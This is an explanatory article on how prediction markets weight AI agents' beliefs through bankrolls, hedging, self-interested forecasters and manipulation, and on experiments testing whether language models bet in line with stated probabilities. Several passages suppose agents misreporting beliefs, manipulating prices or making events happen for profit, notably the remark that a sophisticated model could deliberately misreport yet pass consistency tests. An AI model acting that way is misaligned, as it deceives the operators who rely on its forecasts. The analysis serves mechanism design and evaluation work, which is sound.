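An operator that wants the unweighted mean of the agents' credences can sometimes recover it. If an agent has log utility, the operator can calculate its credence c from its order x as c = π + xπ(1 − π)/w, where π is the price and w is the agent's bankroll. For example, if agent A has $300 and orders 187.5 contracts at 80 cents, its credence is 0.8 + 187.5 × 0.16/300 = 0.9. The operator can do this for every agent and take a plain average. The result will be wrong if the agents don't have log utility, and an outsider who sees only the price can't do this calculation.

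### How winning changes the weights

The operator chooses only the opening bankrolls. Once the agents start betting, money passes from the losers to the winners, and each agent's weight changes with its bankroll.

When A and B have credences of 0.9 and 0.5, start with $100 each and trade at 70 cents, A spends $66.67 on 95.24 contracts and keeps $33.33. If the event happens, the contracts pay $95.24 and A has $128.57. Each agent's bankroll is multiplied by its credence divided by the price, which is 0.9/0.7 for A and 0.5/0.7 for B, so B's falls to $71.43. If they then bet on another event of the same kind with the same credences, the price will be 75.7 cents. If the first event does not happen, each bankroll is instead multiplied by (1 − credence)/(1 − price). A is left with $33.33, B has $166.67, and the next price is 56.7 cents.

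Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule applied to agents. Each agent's share of the money is the prior probability that the agent's probabilities are right. The agent's credence is the likelihood of the event if the agent is right, and the price, which averages those likelihoods, is the event's overall probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the overall probability, and a win or loss changes the agent's share of the money in the same way. A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.643. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, find a similar result for a simple betting scheme in which agents report honestly and reinvest their winnings. The combined forecast is the same as in Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method that weights models by how well they have predicted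 so far.

Shifts in bankrolls can make the market price track past results even if no agent learns. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with random, fixed credences who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price closely followed how often the event had happened so far. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and the richest agents had credences near two thirds. The distribution of money across credences matched the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign after starting with a uniform prior and seeing the same 15 results.

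They also prove a guarantee about accuracy. It uses log loss, which adds up, over all the events, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Let L be the total log loss of the price, L_i the total for agent i, and w_i the agent's share of the money at the start. After any number of events, the agent's share is w_i × exp(L − L_i). A share can't be more than 1, so

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)

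The price's total loss can exceed that of any agent, even the best one, by only a limited amount. This limit holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picked. With two equally funded agents, the price's total loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69, more than the better agent's. With 100 equally funded agents, the limit is 4.6. Because the limit applies to the total, the average excess per event shrinks toward zero as events accumulate.

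The opening bankrolls therefore matter less and less over a long series of events. In the market with ten separately funded copies of A, B starts with a tenth of the copies' combined money. If the events happen half the time, as B thinks, B catches up with that total after about five events on average.

The guarantee is of little use for a single event, though, because the weights are still the ones the operator chose. It is also of limited use when the questions cover different subjects. An agent that is excellent on medicine and poor on elections has one bankroll for both, so its losses on elections reduce its influence on medical questions.

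Luo and colleagues avoid this by setting weights separately for each question. Each model submits a forecast and a wager. Its payout is

wager × (its score − a baseline from the other models' reports − d × wager)

where d is a constant that the operator chooses. A risk-neutral model does best by wagering its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2d, or nothing if it expects to do worse. The final forecast weights each model by its wager. Luo and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each of which learned from its own past payouts when to wager more. The combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods that train the weights centrally with access to every model's internal state. The weights now depend on how well each model judges its own advantage, and Luo and colleagues note that overconfident models may wager too much.

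### Which agents keep their money

The guarantee compares the price with the best single agent, which may be a low standard. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues study agents with fixed credences that bet repeatedly on an event with a fixed probability. If they all make full Kelly bets, the agent with the lowest expected log loss ends up with all the money, and the price converges to that agent's credence.

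For A and B, this can make a good price worse. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, so the opening price of 70 cents is right. Both credences are off by 0.2, but A's log loss is large in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, because A gave that outcome a probability of only 0.1. A's expected loss per event is 0.76 and B's is 0.69, so B ends up with all the money and the price settles at 50 cents. The guarantee still holds, since the price does about as well as B, but a price that stayed at 70 cents would have lost only 0.61 per event. Equal weights do better than the best agent here because the two agents' errors are in opposite directions.

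Smaller bets can keep one agent from taking all the money. Kets and colleagues simulated two agents with credences of 0.3 and 0.8 betting on an event with a true probability of 0.6. With full Kelly bets, the agent at 0.8 took all the money and the price went to 80 cents. When the agents staked only 1% of the Kelly amount, both kept some money and the long-run average price was about 60 cents. Highly risk-averse agents gave much the same result. With a third agent at 0.5, all three survived when bets were tiny, but only the new agent survived with full Kelly bets.

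An agent with credence c that stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly bet at price π behaves like a full Kelly bettor with credence λc + (1 − λ)π. Suppose A has credence 0.9, B has credence 0.5, each makes a quarter of the Kelly bet, and the true probability is 0.7. If A has nearly all the money, the price is close to 90 cents and B bets as if its credence were 0.8. That is closer to the truth than A's 0.9, so B gains on A. If B has nearly all the money, the price is close to 50 cents, A bets as if its credence were 0.6, and A gains on B. Neither can drive the other out. This requires the truth to lie between the two credences. Kets and colleagues prove that if it lies outside that range, the agent nearer to it ends up with all the money, even if the bets are small.

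Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, dispute the claim that the price then becomes accurate. They repeated the simulation with a million runs. For most of the probabilities they tried, the average price still differed from the true probability, erring toward the belief of the agent with the lower expected log loss. The error was much larger when agents staked a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, as real bettors might. It disappears only as the bets shrink toward zero. By their calculation, staking 1% of the Kelly amount corresponds to a γ of roughly 75 to 120, far more caution than people show in experiments.

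That objection has less force for AI agents, since a designer can program any fraction. But with tiny bets, money moves slowly, so the weights take a long time to reflect anyone's record. Although Bottazzi and Giachini criticize the original finding, the published version of their paper reports that when both agents survive, the average price loses less information about the true probability than either agent's credence does. The less accurate agent's survival therefore does help, though not as much as Kets and colleagues thought.

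Learning from the price can undo the benefit. Bottazzi and Giachini consider an agent that adopts the last price as its credence. If B did this, every new price would lie between the old price and A's credence of 0.9, so the price could only rise, even if the event repeatedly failed to happen. B's original view would gradually disappear from the market, even if it was correct. This matters for AI agents because many can look up the current price before they forecast.

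An agent's wealth may reflect luck rather than accuracy. In *Betting, selection, and luck* (2019), Bottazzi and Giachini show that for a large class of betting strategies, luck alone can decide who ends up with the money. In the extreme case, two risk-neutral agents stake everything they have. If A and B each bet $100 on opposite sides at 50 cents, a single event leaves one of them with $200 and the other with nothing.

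### Past success and present belief

A price weighted by past success can be a better forecast than the mean credence, but it is a less accurate measure of what the agents believe. After A won the first bet, the price of the next contract was 75.7 cents instead of 70. The price was higher because A, the more confident agent, had become richer, but an onlooker would conclude that the agents had become more confident.

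The improvement in the forecast depends on how much agents differ in skill and whether their records reveal it. In real markets, a few traders seem to matter far more than the rest. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues analyzed about $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket from 2023 to 2025. As The Jerusalem Post reports, they found that roughly 3% of traders accounted for most price discovery, the process by which prices take in new information. This suggests an accurate price need not reflect the average trader. The finding doesn't show that these traders mattered more because of their bankrolls, since a trader can also move the price by trading before others do.

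The unweighted average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants in an online sports forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite. A market that gradually hands all the money to one agent would lose the advantage of averaging. The contest is evidence for the plain average, but it doesn't rule out weighting, since some weighted average might have done better.

### How the price reacts to news

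Bankrolls also affect how far the price moves when agents learn something new. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models agents that start with different opinions, see the same news before they trade, and agree on how strong the evidence is. It proves that the price typically moves less than a single rational agent's probability would.

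Suppose A and B see evidence that is four times as likely if the event is true as if it is false. Each agent multiplies its odds by four, so A's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.973 and B's from 0.5 to 0.8. With log utility and equal bankrolls, the price is the average of the two updated probabilities, 88.6 cents. Without the evidence, the price would have been 70 cents. An onlooker who treated that price as a probability and updated it on the same evidence would get 0.903.

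At 90.3 cents, A's credence is only 0.070 above the price while B's is 0.103 below it, so B would want to sell more contracts than A wanted to buy, and the price has to fall. Ottaviani and Sørensen trace this to the way attitudes to risk change with wealth. Under log utility, agents take larger risks as they get richer. Good news raises the price of the contracts the optimist wants to buy, which leaves the optimist worse off and more cautious. The pessimist, who is selling, gains and becomes bolder. Under constant absolute risk aversion, wealth doesn't change how much risk agents take, so the price rises from 75 to 92.3 cents, just as a probability of 0.75 would rise to 0.923.

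Fixed budgets have a similar effect on risk-neutral agents. Ottaviani and Sørensen give the example of a soccer match between Italy and Denmark. When news favors Italy, contracts on Italy become more expensive, so Italy's backers can afford fewer of them, while Denmark's backers can afford more of theirs. The market clears only if some of Denmark's backers switch to Italy. The agent who is now indifferent between the two bets started out more doubtful about Italy than the agent who was indifferent before, so the price of Italy contracts rises less than it otherwise would.

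The effect grows as agents disagree more. If credences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the price without news is 50 cents. The evidence in the example should raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.8, but the price rises only to 72 cents if the agents have log utility, and to 67 cents if they are risk-neutral with fixed budgets. The price reacts even less when agents with extreme opinions hold more of the money, because bankrolls determine how much each opinion counts.

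The price of 88.6 cents is still exactly the mean of A's and B's new credences, so it reflects what they believe. But an average of several beliefs doesn't change with evidence the way a single belief would.

The price also depends on whether the agents traded before the news. If A and B have traded at 70 cents and still hold their contracts when the news arrives, the price rises to 90.3 cents and neither wants to trade further. A's contracts are worth more after the news, so at the new price A has about $119 and B about $81. Weighting their credences of 0.973 and 0.8 by those amounts gives 0.903. If the market had opened after the news, the same beliefs would have produced a lower price, equal to the agents' mean credence.

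## Outside stakes and hedging

So far, agents A and B could gain or lose only through their bets. If they also have outside stakes, the price can move even if neither agent's beliefs change.

How outside stakes affect the price depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that will lose money if a port closes can insure itself by buying contracts that pay if it closes, even at a price above its credence. This hedging makes feared events look more likely and hoped-for events look less likely. An agent that cares about the price itself, perhaps because someone will base a decision on it, has a reason to manipulate the price in whichever direction favors the decision it wants. An agent that can influence the event may also buy contracts and then make the event happen, in which case the price may be accurate but reflects the agent's plans.

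### Hedging against the event

Suppose every agent has log utility and a bankroll w, and will receive an extra Δ dollars from outside the market if the event happens. A negative Δ is a loss. An agent with credence c that buys x contracts at price π will then have w + Δ + x(1 − π) if the event happens, and still w − xπ if it does not. Maximizing expected utility as before gives

x = [w(c − π) − Δπ(1 − c)] / (π(1 − π))

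The w(c − π) part would remain without a stake, and the rest is the hedge. When an agent's credence equals the price, a stake makes it sell exactly Δ contracts instead of staying out of the market, so that it ends up with the same amount of money whatever happens.

If m is the mean credence, the orders sum to zero when w(m − π) = Δπ(1 − m), so the price is

π = wm/(w + Δ(1 − m))

He and Treich give this formula as a limit on their result that log utility makes the price equal the mean credence. For A and B, m is 0.7. If each has $100 and will gain $50 from the event, the price is 70/115, or 60.9 cents. If each will instead lose $50, the price is 70/85, or 82.4 cents, although their credences are the same in both cases.

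The formula is simpler when written in odds. The odds implied by the price equal the odds of the mean credence multiplied by w/(w + Δ), so the effect on the price depends on the size of the stake relative to the bankroll. If each agent had $1,000, a $50 gain would lower the price only to 69 cents.

A risk-neutral agent ignores a fixed gain of this kind, because the gain doesn't change the expected profit on any contract. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion orders Δ fewer contracts than it otherwise would. With r = 0.01, the price for A and B falls from 75 to 64.5 cents if each gains $50, and rises to 83.2 cents if each loses $50.

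### When stakes cancel

Agents with different stakes partly insure one another. Under log utility with equal bankrolls, the general formula has the average of each agent's Δ(1 − c) in place of Δ(1 − m). If the stakes average zero and are unrelated to credence, that average is zero, so the price is again the mean credence.

Outside stakes can move the price even when they average zero. If A gains $50 from the event and B loses $50, the price is 77.8 cents. B's hedge is larger than A's because the size of the hedge depends on 1 − c, which is 0.5 for B and 0.1 for A. If A loses $50 and B gains $50, the price is 63.6 cents. Under constant absolute risk aversion, these stakes would cancel exactly, because every agent hedges its whole stake whatever its credence.

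In a large market, stakes that have many unrelated causes may nearly cancel. Suppose 100 agents each have a credence of 0.7 and a bankroll of $100, and a separate coin toss decides whether each agent gains or loses $50 if the event happens. Their average stake will usually be within about $5 of zero, which moves the price by about a cent at most. But if the agents are copies of one model and share its stake, the average is $50 or −$50 however many copies there are, and the price is 60.9 or 82.4 cents. Copies might share a stake because one owner runs them all, or because training made the model prefer one of the outcomes.

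### Why bets cannot separate belief from desire

An observer who knows an agent's stake as well as its bankroll can still work backward from its order to its credence. With log utility,

c = π(w + Δ + x(1 − π)) / (w + Δπ)

Hanson raised the difficulty that an agent may value money differently in the two outcomes for reasons that do not appear in any account. Suppose a dollar is worth nine times as much to an agent if the event happens as it is if the event does not happen. If this agent's credence is 0.5, it will bet as though the odds were nine to one in favor of the event. At every price, it will place the same order as an agent like A, which has a credence of 0.9 and values a dollar equally in both outcomes.

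No amount of betting data can distinguish the two. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, states the general result, which decision theorists have known for decades. For any credence strictly between 0 and 1, some utility function that depends on the outcome would explain all of an agent's choices among bets. Observers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent values money equally in both outcomes. They can check whether such an agent could have made the observed bets, but the agent with a credence of 0.5 would pass this check because A could have made the same bets.

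Scoring rules have the same problem, because choosing a report amounts to choosing one bet from a menu. In 1988, Kadane and Winkler described the missing assumption as a "no stake" condition, which requires that the forecaster's wealth not depend on the event, apart from the payment for the forecast.

### What happened when people had stakes

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010; published in a journal in 2013) tested the effect of stakes on 301 people, most of them students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, such as rolling a number from 1 to 25, participants made a choice that implied a probability. The true probabilities were known, so Armantier and Treich could measure the errors directly. In the basic version, a quadratic scoring rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

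Some participants were also promised a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. As the theory predicts for risk-averse people, they reported significantly lower probabilities than participants without a bonus. Others received 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event, and the more they bet, the larger the error in their reported probabilities. The effects went in the predicted directions, but their sizes did not always match the predictions.

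The theory also predicts that participants who can bet may give the same report at different credences. For example, a participant with log utility over the money from the experiment, who can stake up to 2,000 francs at even odds, does best to report exactly 0.5 for every credence from 0.5 to 0.7. As the credence rises within this range, the participant bets more on the event instead of raising the report. An observer would need to see the bet to tell these credences apart.

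Errors grew when Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, making the top prize slightly larger than a graduate's monthly starting salary. Participants whose payments were hypothetical made smaller errors on average, but their answers were noisier. Errors were also larger when the probabilities were harder to work out, which expected utility theory does not predict, so some of what looks like caution may come from confusion.

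### Paying in lottery tickets or for one task

One common fix is to pay forecasters in lottery tickets. Under a binarized scoring rule, a better forecast raises the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the payment. Since there are only two possible payments, forecasters maximize their expected utility by maximizing their chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

Paying a forecaster in tickets for a prize works only if the prize is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. Tsakas shows that the reported odds equal the odds the forecaster believes, multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value if the event happens to its value if it does not. Suppose an agent with log utility has $100, will gain $50 if the event happens, and can win a $10 prize. The prize adds log(160/150), or 0.065, to its utility if the event happens, and log(110/100),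 or 0.095, if it does not. An agent with a credence of 0.7 will report about 0.61. Tickets remove the distortion from risk aversion but leave nearly all of the distortion from the stake. An experimenter who controls the stake can avoid the remaining distortion by paying the stake in tickets for the same prize.

Another repair addresses hedging between tasks, which Blanco and colleagues examined in 2010. If an experiment includes a bet and another task whose payoff depends on the same event, the experimenter can pay for only one of them, chosen at random. The agent never receives both payments, so it can't use one to offset the other. This prevents hedging against stakes the experimenter created, but not against anything the agent gains or loses outside the experiment.

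Methods for recovering an agent's credence despite an unknown stake are demanding. Tsakas describes two that Jaffray and Karni proposed in 1999. One assumes a limit on how much the agent can value any outcome, and approaches the true credence only as the payments become extremely large. The other assumes that the hidden stake is money, and measures the stake before the credence.

### Detecting the direction of a misreport

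Tsakas proposes a less demanding test that shows only whether a report is too high or too low. The experimenter needs an action that would make the event even slightly more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign if the event is that candidate's victory.

After the agent reports a probability under a binarized rule, the experimenter offers it a choice between two coin tosses. In the risky option, if the coin lands heads, the agent wins the prize and the experimenter makes the donation; if it lands tails, neither happens. In the hedging option, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. The donation has a 50% chance either way, so the agent's choice doesn't affect the election. It only determines whether the agent wins the prize when the donation has made victory more likely or when there is no donation.

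An agent that values the prize more if the candidate wins will choose the risky option, and its report was too high. If the agent values the prize more when the candidate loses, it will choose the hedging option, and its report was too low. The agent in the lottery-ticket example, which has a credence of 0.7 but reports 0.61, would choose to hedge. If an agent is indifferent between the options, its report was accurate.

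The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the donation helps. However, the coin must be fair, the agent must believe that the experimenter will follow through, and the agent must not care about the donation for its own sake. The last condition could be hard to check in a language model, which might object to political donations whatever it thinks of the candidate.

### Agents that care about the decision

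People often want a forecast because they have to make a decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster how likely it is to rain on the day of a ceremony. If the probability is high enough, the mayor will rent a banquet hall instead of using the park. The forecaster has ties to the owner of the hall and will get a kickback if the mayor rents it.

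Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more, and the forecaster then receives a $20 kickback. Suppose also that a quadratic scoring rule costs the forecaster, on average, $100 times the square of the difference between their report and their credence. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% loses $1 on average by reporting 50%, but gains $20 from the kickback. Reporting 50% is profitable for any credence between about 5% and 50%.

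Boutilier solves this by subtracting the forecaster's benefit from the payment. The mayor pays the usual score, minus $20 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster faces an ordinary proper scoring rule. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision taken. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can later check what she decided.

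The deduction may discourage experts from taking part. An expert who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway might prefer to say nothing and keep the kickback. To prevent this, no matter what the expert expects, the mayor must pay enough to offset what the expert would have gained from their favorite decision.

She must also know how large the kickback is. If she deducts $15 when the true figure is $20, the forecaster still gains $5 by changing the decision, and will report 50% for any credence between about 28% and 50%. The damage is limited because the forecaster gains only by changing the decision, and this is worthwhile only when their credence is fairly close to the threshold, where the mayor loses less by choosing wrongly. Boutilier derives general limits on this damage, which tighten as the operator learns more about the expert's interests.

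The method becomes expensive in a market. Under an ordinary market scoring rule, each new forecaster pays off the previous one, so the operator pays only for the final forecast. When the experts are self-interested, the operator's subsidy appears to grow in proportion to their number, even if they all want the same decision.

Paying an expert for forecasts can give the expert a stake in the decision, even if they had none before. If a company asks whether each of two products would succeed and launches only one, it never finds out about the other, so the expert may steer the company toward the product whose forecast will earn the better score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes the work on this problem. Chen and colleagues offer one solution, in which the company gives every option some chance of being chosen and scales up the scores for unlikely choices. However, the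 company must then sometimes launch the product it thinks is worse.

### When nobody knows the agents' interests

Boutilier's rule works only if the operator knows what to deduct. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) consider an operator who doesn't know this. They prove that if a decision depends at all on the experts' beliefs, no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced.

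In one example, a city will spend $30 million on flood barriers plus $100 million times the average probability of a flood that 20 experts report. It has $5 million to pay the experts. Under the scheme that Wüthrich and colleagues propose, an expert who misreports the probability by d loses d²/24 million dollars on average. Overstating it by d also raises the city's spending by 5d million dollars. If the expert receives a tenth of a percent of that spending, the gain is 0.005d million dollars. When d is small enough, the loss is smaller than the gain because it depends on d² rather than d, so some overstatement is profitable however small the expert's outside interest is. In this case, the expert gains most by overstating the probability by 6 percentage points. If all 20 experts do the same, the city spends $6 million too much.

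The unavoidable distortion grows with the experts' combined outside interest and with how sensitive the decision is to their reports, and it shrinks as the budget grows. Decisions that jump at a threshold are the worst case, because for some beliefs even a tiny outside interest can shift the decision by at least a sixteenth of the jump. For decisions that change smoothly, the operator can reduce the distortion by concentrating payments where a report has the most influence. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this is close to the best any scheme can do for one family of such decisions.

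Adding experts helps if their combined outside interest stays the same, since each then has less influence, but not if each new expert brings as much outside interest as the existing ones. In the flood example, 100 copies of an agent that receives 0.1% of the spending would each also exaggerate by 6 points, and the city would still overspend by $6 million.

The operator can do better if the outside interest comes from a bribe. A briber pays only if it expects to profit, so a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable and restore honest reports. If a construction company earns 5% of whatever the city spends, a budget of $100 million is enough to deter it when there is one expert, $5 million when there are 20, and $1 million when there are 100. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a fixed budget over more experts gives each less reason to work hard on the forecast.

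### Agents that can make the event happen

Suppose an agent thinks an event has a 50% chance and could raise that to 90% by spending $20. If it has no stake in the event, it has no reason to do so. But if it can buy 100 contracts at 50 cents each, which pay $1 each if the event happens, and then act, it expects to make $40 on the contracts, or $20 after subtracting the $20 it spends. The market gives it a reason to interfere whenever it can buy more than 50 contracts at that price.

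Once the agent has decided to act, its credence is 0.9, and a price of 90 cents would match that belief and be accurate. The harm comes from the event itself, which the operator may have wanted to prevent. As Wüthrich and colleagues recount, Shi and colleagues studied this problem in 2009 with cases such as an employee who predicts that software will ship late and then delays it. They found that removing the incentive for harmful actions can cost up to n times as much when there are n forecasters.

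### Does manipulation make prices worse?

Robin Hanson has argued that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. To hold the price at 80 cents when the event has a 70% chance, a manipulator must keep buying contracts for 10 cents more than they are worth. Anyone who knows the true chance can profit by selling to the manipulator. That profit attracts informed traders and gives others a reason to do research, so the manipulator subsidizes the traders who correct the price.

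*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders with different budgets and attitudes to risk. In each of 100 rounds, the traders received noisy signals about where the election stood, updated their valuations and placed orders. The simulation also included a "whale", a rich trader whose valuation stayed fixed at 0.6, which was 10 percentage points above the expected true value. Smart and colleagues varied the whale's share of the money and ran the simulation 100 times for each share.

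The whale needed about 40% of all the money to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues' formula for the price once it settles is the bankroll-weighted average under log utility, which here becomes:

price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation

The whale raises the price by 4 cents if it holds 40% of the money and its valuation is 10 points too high. The formula contains no threshold, so 40% is probably the share at which the error became large enough to distinguish from the market's ordinary noise.

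Distortions lasted longer when the other traders were slow to learn. Smart and colleagues also let traders move their valuations toward the market price, which they call herding. Mild herding had little effect on how quickly the price recovered. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and oscillated.

The simulation supports part of Hanson's argument, because well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present. It can't test the rest, because the set of traders was fixed and their information did not improve with effort, so the profits could not attract new traders or pay for research. The whale also had a mistaken valuation rather than an outside motive. A manipulator that gains from a false price could keep bringing in money after losing its first bankroll.

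Whether a manipulator harms or helps therefore depends partly on how much money the informed traders have. Suppose everyone has log utility, the informed traders know the event has a 70% chance, and the manipulator bets as if it were certain. To keep the pricing error below 1 cent, the informed traders need more than 29 times the manipulator's money.

That much money only protects the accuracy the market already had. A manipulator makes the market more accurate only if the profits from trading against the manipulator pay for information that nobody would otherwise have gathered. If research costs $50 and the price is 10 cents off, the research is profitable only for a trader who can buy or sell more than 500 contracts near that price. Traders must also trust their own findings over the price, or they will mistake the manipulator's orders for news.

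Much of the evidence that markets resist manipulation comes from exchanges that limited how much anyone could bet. Smart and colleagues point out that PredictIt capped bets at $3,500 per market as recently as 2025, while some newer platforms accept positions worth millions. Wüthrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which manipulated prices persisted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little trading.

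A closed market of AI agents may lack the protection Hanson describes, because the operator fixes the number of agents and their bankrolls. Suppose five agents have log utility and equal bankrolls, and four of them correctly believe that an event has a 70% chance. If the fifth bets as if the event were certain, the price is 76 cents. The other four expect to profit, but they have no more money to bet until the event is settled, and the operator may need to use the price before then.

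## Experiments on whether a single AI agent bets what it believes

The price calculations for agents A and B assume that each agent has a credence and a stable attitude to risk, but a language model may have neither. It will produce a probability when asked for one, but it might not use that number when it bets, and rewording the question might change the bet.

Researchers can test whether bets match beliefs more directly with models than with people. A person who has just stated a probability may make a later choice to be consistent with it. With a model, researchers can ask for the probability in one conversation and the choice in another, with no memory of the first, and repeat both as often as they like.

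### Stated probabilities and decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, to test whether a stated probability could be the credence behind a model's decisions. If it is, it should reflect all the information the model has about the outcome, so also knowing the decision should not help predict the outcome. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease in only one of them. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the diagnoses reflected information that the stated probability left out.

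As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should also shift steadily toward those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues show that a model passes both tests exactly when its behavior could have come from a roughly rational agent whose credence is that probability. They need no assumptions about how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis or a false alarm.

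The models worked on four clinical tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used simulated cases of children with fever or crying, based on probabilities from an expert in pediatric medicine. In each task, a model saw 200 cases five times each. It gave a probability that the patient had the condition, and separately chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

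In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained some information that the stated probability lacked. Yamin and colleagues measured this by predicting the true condition first from the probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The reduction was larger for heart disease (16%) than for fever (2%). Choices clearly rose with the stated probability in nine combinations. In six others they may have stayed level in places, and in one, Llama on fever, they moved in the opposite direction. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models.

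The extra information in the decisions could help someone reading a market, because a bet might reveal something that the agent would leave out if asked. But passing both tests would not prove that a model believes what it states. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass. An agent with an outside stake could also pass, since the tests allow it to value outcomes in any way.

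### Bets against the stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found that models' bets can be inconsistent with the probabilities they state. They asked seven models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet to maximize either expected profit or expected log utility. A model that had stated a probability above the market's should have bet on "yes."

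Each model bet on the side implied by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Under log utility, most of the models would have come closer to their own best bet by not betting. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all placed exactly the right bet on a mispriced fair coin toss.

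However, the models stated their probabilities before they saw the market's, and the betting prompt told them to estimate again. Suppose a model states 60%, sees a market probability of 80%, takes it as evidence and raises its estimate to 82%. It will then bet on "yes," which matches its new estimate but counts as a bet against its old one. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print also includes a worked example of a "yes" bet but not of a "no" bet, which could have skewed the answers. Random bets would match the stated probabilities about half the time, so a match rate below half suggests that something pushed the bets in a particular direction.

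Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by offering models bets with payoffs but no market price to learn from. They word each decision in three equivalent ways. For example, they offer a bet that wins two points or loses one, which is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third. They also tell the model to act if the probability is above one third, or tell it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The model should make the same choice each time. Nine models answered 16 such questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

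Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about a case to estimate a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the best models' predictability above chance, but it predicted weaker models' answers much less well.

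Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt described it as a threshold or in terms of errors. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be a form of risk aversion. In a market, it would lead an agent to trade less than its credence warranted. The effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail. The newest model that Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results are weak evidence about current agents.

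Smolin and Wilder's results also cast doubt on whether a model has a single credence. They had two models each reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two copies of a model could therefore start with the same information and bet on opposite sides of a market.

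### Confidence and the size of a bet

A model that decides whether to answer a question is also making a kind of bet. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models without extended reasoning answer a question, report their confidence, and then choose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence tracked that choice more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. So a number can match an agent's behavior well and still be a poor forecast of whether the agent is right.

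The amount at risk should also matter. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the prompt set heavy penalties for errors. A simple rule based on their stated confidence would have avoided much of the loss. This suggests that an agent may bet too much even when its stated confidence reflects how unsure it is.

In Todasco (2025), *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, models chose the size of their bets. Three models, the predictors, predicted whether each of six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only made predictions, and in the other they also started with a million imaginary coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds. Each predictor completed each condition three times, which gave 5,400 predictions per condition.

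| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The models' predictions were 81.5% accurate with betting and 79.1% accurate without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). But the models bet more on predictions that were more likely to be right, so the stakes could be used to rank the predictions. In an earlier test, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), three models named the odds they considered fair for their own answers. Except for GPT-4o, those odds were not significantly related to accuracy or stated confidence.

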